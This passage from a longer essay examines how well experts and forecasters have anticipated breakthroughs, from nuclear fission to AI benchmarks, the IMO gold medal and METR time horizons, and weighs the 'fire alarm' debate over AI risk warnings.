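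Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read the report and soon thought of another method. If an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a chain reaction could sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret from outsiders. But even Szilard didn't know which element would work. In December 1938, after years of failed searches, he told the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That same week, chemists in Berlin were finding the first evidence of fission in uranium. This supports Yudkowsky's first premise more strongly than Rutherford's remark does, because the person who had thought longest about chain reactions had no warning either.

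According to Szilard's recollections, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" early in 1939. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi put the chance at ten percent, and Rabi replied that this was not remote if it might kill them. Yudkowsky presents the estimate as 90 percent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which makes a rough guess sound like a firm belief. The guess was soon out of date, because by March experiments in New York and Paris had found that fission released extra neutrons. The Paris group published its result in Nature. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later thought nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits that he has lost the citation.

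For about eighteen months, outsiders could read most of what the experts knew about fission. A review published in January 1940 covered nearly a hundred papers on the subject. The papers showed that a chain reaction was plausible, but not whether anybody could make a bomb small enough to carry. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb, and the British government kept their memorandum secret. American physicists also began to withhold papers that year.

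In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He took their silence as a clue that the United States was working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet one. Governments hid the evidence between 1940 and 1945, so most people first heard of the weapon in August 1945. No such evidence existed before December 1938, when fission was discovered.

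### How such cases are chosen

Each of these stories involves a famous expert, an embarrassing prediction and a quick success. Writers repeat them because they are striking. Nobody collects quotations from experts who said that something was decades away and were right, though Yudkowsky accepts that there were many such experts.

False alarms are also easy to leave out. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, no power station runs on fusion.

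The value of a pessimistic forecast depends on how often experts make it when a breakthrough is near and how often they make it when one is far away. Suppose they say "decades away" 95 percent of the time when this is true, and 80 percent of the time when the breakthrough is less than five years off. The forecast then multiplies the odds of a long wait by only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. If experts say it in only 20 percent of the near cases, the factor is 4.75 and the forecast is quite informative.

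The stories about Wright and Fermi show that the second percentage is above zero, but not whether it is closer to 20 or 80. In a fairer test, researchers would start with a list of technologies chosen for some other reason and look up what experts said about each one five years before it arrived. The list would also have to include technologies that never arrived.

### Replies to the fire-alarm argument

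Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but doubts that people usually need an alarm before they act. She writes that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that when alarms do work, it is often for other reasons. They wake people who are asleep, are unbearably loud, or signal that someone in authority wants the building empty. They also give a cautious person an excuse to look around without relying on their own judgement. Most of these effects can happen gradually. For instance, someone worried about AI who points to a surprising new program or a survey of researchers can be easier to take seriously than someone who only reports a feeling.

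In her account, groups normally respond to danger gradually, as people react to one another. One person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another goes to check, and the group's concern rises or falls with what they find. Each person who leaves makes it less embarrassing for the next to do so. Her examples include genetic engineering, where a few scientists' worries about certain experiments led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, and damage to the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were causing this damage, and several countries then restricted them.

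A reader of *Beyond fire alarms* answered that if alarms are rare, that is the problem. The reader asked why, if gradual discussion works so well, COVID-19 became so bad and the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters happened. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets warned against launching, but their managers overruled them. Another reader objected that people know from experience what a fire is and how to respond, but have no such experience of a machine far more intelligent than they are.

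The ozone case gives some support to both sides. Countries restricted CFCs in spray cans before anyone had found the hole over Antarctica, which fits Grace's account. But the main international treaty came in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole. Gradual concern was enough for some early measures, but the dramatic discovery probably helped bring about the treaty.

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance, when nobody has to look frightened, how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone must then do. AI companies have since done something similar by naming capabilities that would require stricter precautions, such as the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's risk reports. These thresholds partly answer Yudkowsky's 2017 complaint that nobody had described a convincing alarm. However, the company that writes a threshold can usually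 revise it, and often decides whether its own model has crossed it.

The reaction to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a partial test of the argument. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a reference page on the debate, notes that AI had passed several earlier milestones without most people concluding that AGI was close. Some people thought ChatGPT was closer to an alarm, because public awareness of and interest in AI safety rose after its release. In May 2023, leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Voicing concern became much more acceptable, and Yudkowsky had not expected such a clear shift before AGI. But the signatories did not agree on when AGI would arrive or what to do about it, and he had predicted that such disagreement would last.

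### What outsiders can see in 2025 and 2026

Some of the most important evidence about current AI comes from models that companies have not released. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by such a model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, so outside mathematicians can test those results without trusting OpenAI. But finished manuscripts don't show how often the model fails or how well it does other kinds of work.

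This is still more than DeepMind revealed when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, since it announced nothing for about 110 days. The cost of such a delay depends on how fast the field is moving. If a measure of ability grows exponentially, the ratio between the hidden frontier and the public one is:

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

In 110 days, METR's time horizons grow 1.4-fold if they double every seven months, but 2.4-fold if they double every 89 days. Companies that keep new models private for 110 days therefore leave outsiders further behind as progress speeds up.

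Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. These are useful for checking a company's claims, but they usually appear on the day of release and so give little advance notice. Some warnings come earlier. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the highest level on its scale of cyber risk, and began to release the model on 3 September. Those 27 days could help an organisation secure its computers, but they are of little use to a ministry planning three years ahead.

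Outside evaluators can learn more than the public can. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, covered unreleased models and gave the public more information than the company's own statements had. But METR needed the company's permission, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from readers. A company that wanted to surprise its competitors could refuse such a review unless the law required it.

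Outsiders can also look for physical signs. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people in wartime secrecy. The largest AI data centres are harder to hide, because they need huge amounts of electricity and listed companies report their spending to investors. Observers can use these signs to estimate how much compute a developer will soon have, and scaling laws then give some idea of what an existing method could do with it. A better method might leave no such signs, since a small team can test an idea on computers the company already owns.

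## How well forecasters anticipated AI advances

Formal forecasts are better evidence than famous quotations of how well experts anticipate AI, because the question, the date and usually the probability are recorded before anyone knows the outcome. Since 2016, researchers have collected such forecasts from AI specialists, volunteers and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting world events).

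### Expert surveys and the wording of questions

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Some estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance within 45 years, by 2061. Others estimated when machines would do every job better and more cheaply, and their 50 percent date was 122 years away. The two forecasts seem inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks.

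The form of the answer also mattered, as respondents who named the year when the chance would reach 50 percent tended to give earlier dates than those who gave a probability for a fixed year. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, the combined dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

Nobody can check those dates yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about nearer milestones. Researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in about ten years, and language models could arguably do this by 2023. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in under six years, but none had by 2022.

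### Atari games

Miles Brundage, whose analysis of AlphaGo appears above, also made forecasts about Atari video games and scored them himself. Researchers run one learning algorithm on about 50 games and take its median score, where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is the level of a professional game tester. In May 2016, Brundage predicted that the best median score would reach 190 to 250 percent by the end of the year. He had extended past records with a straight line and an exponential curve, and expected the result to fall between the two.

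In January 2017, Brundage judged that his forecast of the best score for 2016 had been about right. But his *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) put that score at about 150 percent, or 250 percent if researchers tuned the algorithm separately for each game. Without that tuning, his forecast was too high.

For 2017 Brundage attached a probability to each forecast and calculated a Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22. His calculation includes a forecast he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21.

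Three of the remaining eleven forecasts were ranges for Atari scores that Brundage had extrapolated from past trends. All three came true, with a Brier score of 0.12. The other eight scored 0.25, no better than giving every forecast a 50 percent probability. Brundage had expected AI to do better than people on most speech-recognition tests and to play the difficult game *Montezuma's Revenge* at a superhuman level. He had relied on a few optimistic experts in both cases. All his errors overestimated progress.

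Brundage extrapolated from past progress and gave an 80 percent chance to a median Atari score between 300 and 500 percent. The forecast was correct, as a system called Ape-X reached 434 percent. But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier programs, and the best score with resources like those of 2016 was 223 percent, below the forecast range.

He also gave a 50 percent chance that AI would beat a professional at the strategy game *StarCraft* by the end of 2018. DeepMind's program AlphaStar did so that December, but the public did not hear about it until January.

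### The MATH and MMLU contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts through the prediction platform Hypermind. The forecasters estimated the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, the exam on 57 topics described earlier.

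| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Labelling images altered to fool the program | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The record on the MATH benchmark was 6.9 percent in 2021, and forecasters did not expect it to pass 50 percent until 2025. Google's model Minerva passed 50 percent three years early, but its developers published the result on the day of the forecasting deadline. If they had published it a day later, the record at the deadline would still have been about 7 percent, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

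Low pay may explain some of the error, since participants earned an average of about $20 per question. But Steinhardt had also hired forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, and they had given only about a one-in-four chance that the record would exceed 50 percent even by 2026.

Some forecasters were more accurate in the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports results of 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts Steinhardt had published in July 2022, close to the middle of what he expected. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, and the MMLU result was far outside their range.

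Steinhardt warned that Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5 percent for MMLU seemed too low, because combining two published methods would already give about 74 percent. For MATH, he listed possible improvements and estimated how many points each might add. He identified most sources of progress but forgot that new models would train on more text.

In a comment on Steinhardt's article, one forecaster said they had not answered the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

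### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists, with questions on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to the AI results that followed. QuALITY, in the table, tests understanding of long texts.

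| Outcome | Specialists (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

Superforecasters were especially slow to take account of Minerva. In the first round, held around the time of its release, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the MATH record would exceed 55 percent by 2024. They raised their forecasts in a later round.

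The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

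### The mathematics olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to record a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), the question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent.

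In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's model scored 35 points, just enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the olympiad's organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI, which had not entered, evaluated its own model. A public prediction market on the question resolved as "yes", and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

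The two men had also discussed a looser test, whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano preferred the version that required developers to build the AI before the contest, because it was more precise.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but neither expected the outcome. One way to compare them is to measure surprise in bits, as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability each gave to it, so halving *p* adds one bit.

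| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 (%) | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | 16 | 2.6 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8 | 3.6 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.3 | 5.4 |

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if none did, so the result would be only weak evidence about whose general theory was better. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he noted that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had worked on proving theorems by computer, so the result would hardly test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

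Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4 percent, and whether one did depends heavily on how "hardest" is defined. In 2024, a DeepMind system solved problem 6, usually the hardest, but took far longer than the rules allow. Under Christiano's definition, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which the system failed to solve. In 2025, neither company's model solved problem 6.

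Luck also affected the IMO gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If the exam had included one more hard problem, the same models might have missed gold, so the date of the medal is only a rough guide to when the models' underlying skill improved.

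Even a researcher who worked on OpenAI's reported gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal (2025)* reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company and a former student of Steinhardt's. In 2021 Wei had predicted that AI would score 30 percent on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

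### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Its supporting *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task the company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

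Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the scenario with events in 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A later comparison put it at about 75 percent. At 65 percent, a development predicted to take two years takes just over three, and at 75 percent it takes two years and eight months. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but its timing was far closer than that of forecasts that put similar developments decades away.

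Its authors have changed their dates in both directions. Lifland moved his later in May 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also became less confident of very rapid progress and lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to about 15 percent.

New results then shifted forecasts back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

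Metaculus's median date for the first "weakly general" AI also moved later, from around 2026 in spring 2023 to 2028 by mid-2026. But the question requires one system to pass several specific tests, including the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and a conversation test based on a discontinued prize. The date may have moved partly because forecasters doubt anyone will run the tests.

### The 2025 survey

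Forecasters did better in a survey at the start of 2025, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, with what happened by the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which used nearly the same definition, was 17 years later, so the choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording of the question.

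The last column shows how the actual gain compares with the median forecast.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
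| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

The starting figures for the benchmarks leave out o3, which OpenAI announced during the survey, so respondents who knew that it had scored 24 percent on FrontierMath had an easier task. The revenue baseline was also about four months old, and revenue at the end of 2024 was actually around $6.4 billion. Even from that figure, the two- to threefold annual growth many respondents assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

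Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy also had no clear connection with participants' views on long-term risks. A good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead is therefore weak evidence that a forecast about 2040 is accurate.

### METR's time horizons

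The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. Participants predicted the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

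On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two forecasts. Anthropic had built Mythos before the survey opened, so most of the gain the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened when they were asked.

The forecasts look like extrapolations of an old trend. From 20 April to the end of the year is 255 days, so the expected horizon is:

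1.5 × 2^(255 ÷ doubling time in days) hours

With METR's original doubling time of seven months, this gives 3.4 hours, exactly the experts' median. In January 2026, METR estimated doubling times of 131 days, which gives 5.8 hours, and 89 days, which gives 10.9 hours. These two results assume that 80 percent horizons grow as fast as the 50 percent horizons METR used for those estimates.

The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Even at one doubling every seven months, the record would rise from 1.5 hours to eight in about 17 months, by autumn 2027. Either the experts expected a slowdown or they did not relate their answers to the two questions to each other.

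The same panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The question asked when most panellists would agree that AGI existed, assuming they ever did. Questions about other people's future opinions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an early report on the panel because of confusion over such a question, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Extrapolation and expert judgement

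In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. This helps explain how trend extrapolation could win overall even though progress on AI benchmarks was surprisingly fast.

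In the 2025 survey, the largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents had reasoned that the tasks sounded hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

Extrapolation needs enough data, and there was almost none for MATH in 2021. Steinhardt's method of adding up known improvements was more useful there because it let him estimate what developers could do with existing techniques. It would not have helped much with unpublished methods. There was plenty of data on time horizons, but forecasters had to decide whether the faster growth since 2024 would last.

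### Wrong dates and missing questions

In most of the failures above, people foresaw the advance but misjudged when it would come. Researchers had discussed an olympiad gold medal for years before an AI won one, and the 2021 forecasters expected AI to score 50 percent on MATH eventually. Some people also misjudged the method. Readers of Christiano's post discussed specialised programs for geometry and equations, but the winning systems in 2025 were language models. Hsu forecast the date for Go well but guessed the wrong technique.

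A list of scored forecasts can make AI progress look more foreseeable than it was. It rarely includes advances that nobody foresaw, because someone has to imagine an event before asking forecasters about it. For example, none of the four benchmarks that Steinhardt chose in 2021 tested open-ended conversation, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

Other biases make forecasters look too pessimistic. Forecasts that underestimate progress can be proved wrong before their target date, so they enter the record sooner than overestimates. A 2021 prediction that an AI would win olympiad gold in 2035 was visibly wrong by 2025, but a prediction of AGI for 2035, if it is too early, will not be visibly wrong until 2035. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers when the institute scored them, and the next group resolves in 2030.

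Test designers also prefer tasks that current systems do badly on, and scores near zero can rise a long way but can hardly fall. Brundage noticed the opposite problem in some of his own questions. He had predicted that scores would pass a threshold but set no upper limit, so he could be wrong only by overestimating progress.

Several wrong forecasts can also share one cause. If the four AI outcomes in the tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But all four depended on better language models. If they were certain to happen together or not at all, the combined probability could be as high as 2.3 percent, the probability the superforecasters gave the olympiad medal alone. The true figure is unknown but lies between these two, so the four misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four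 independent misses would be.
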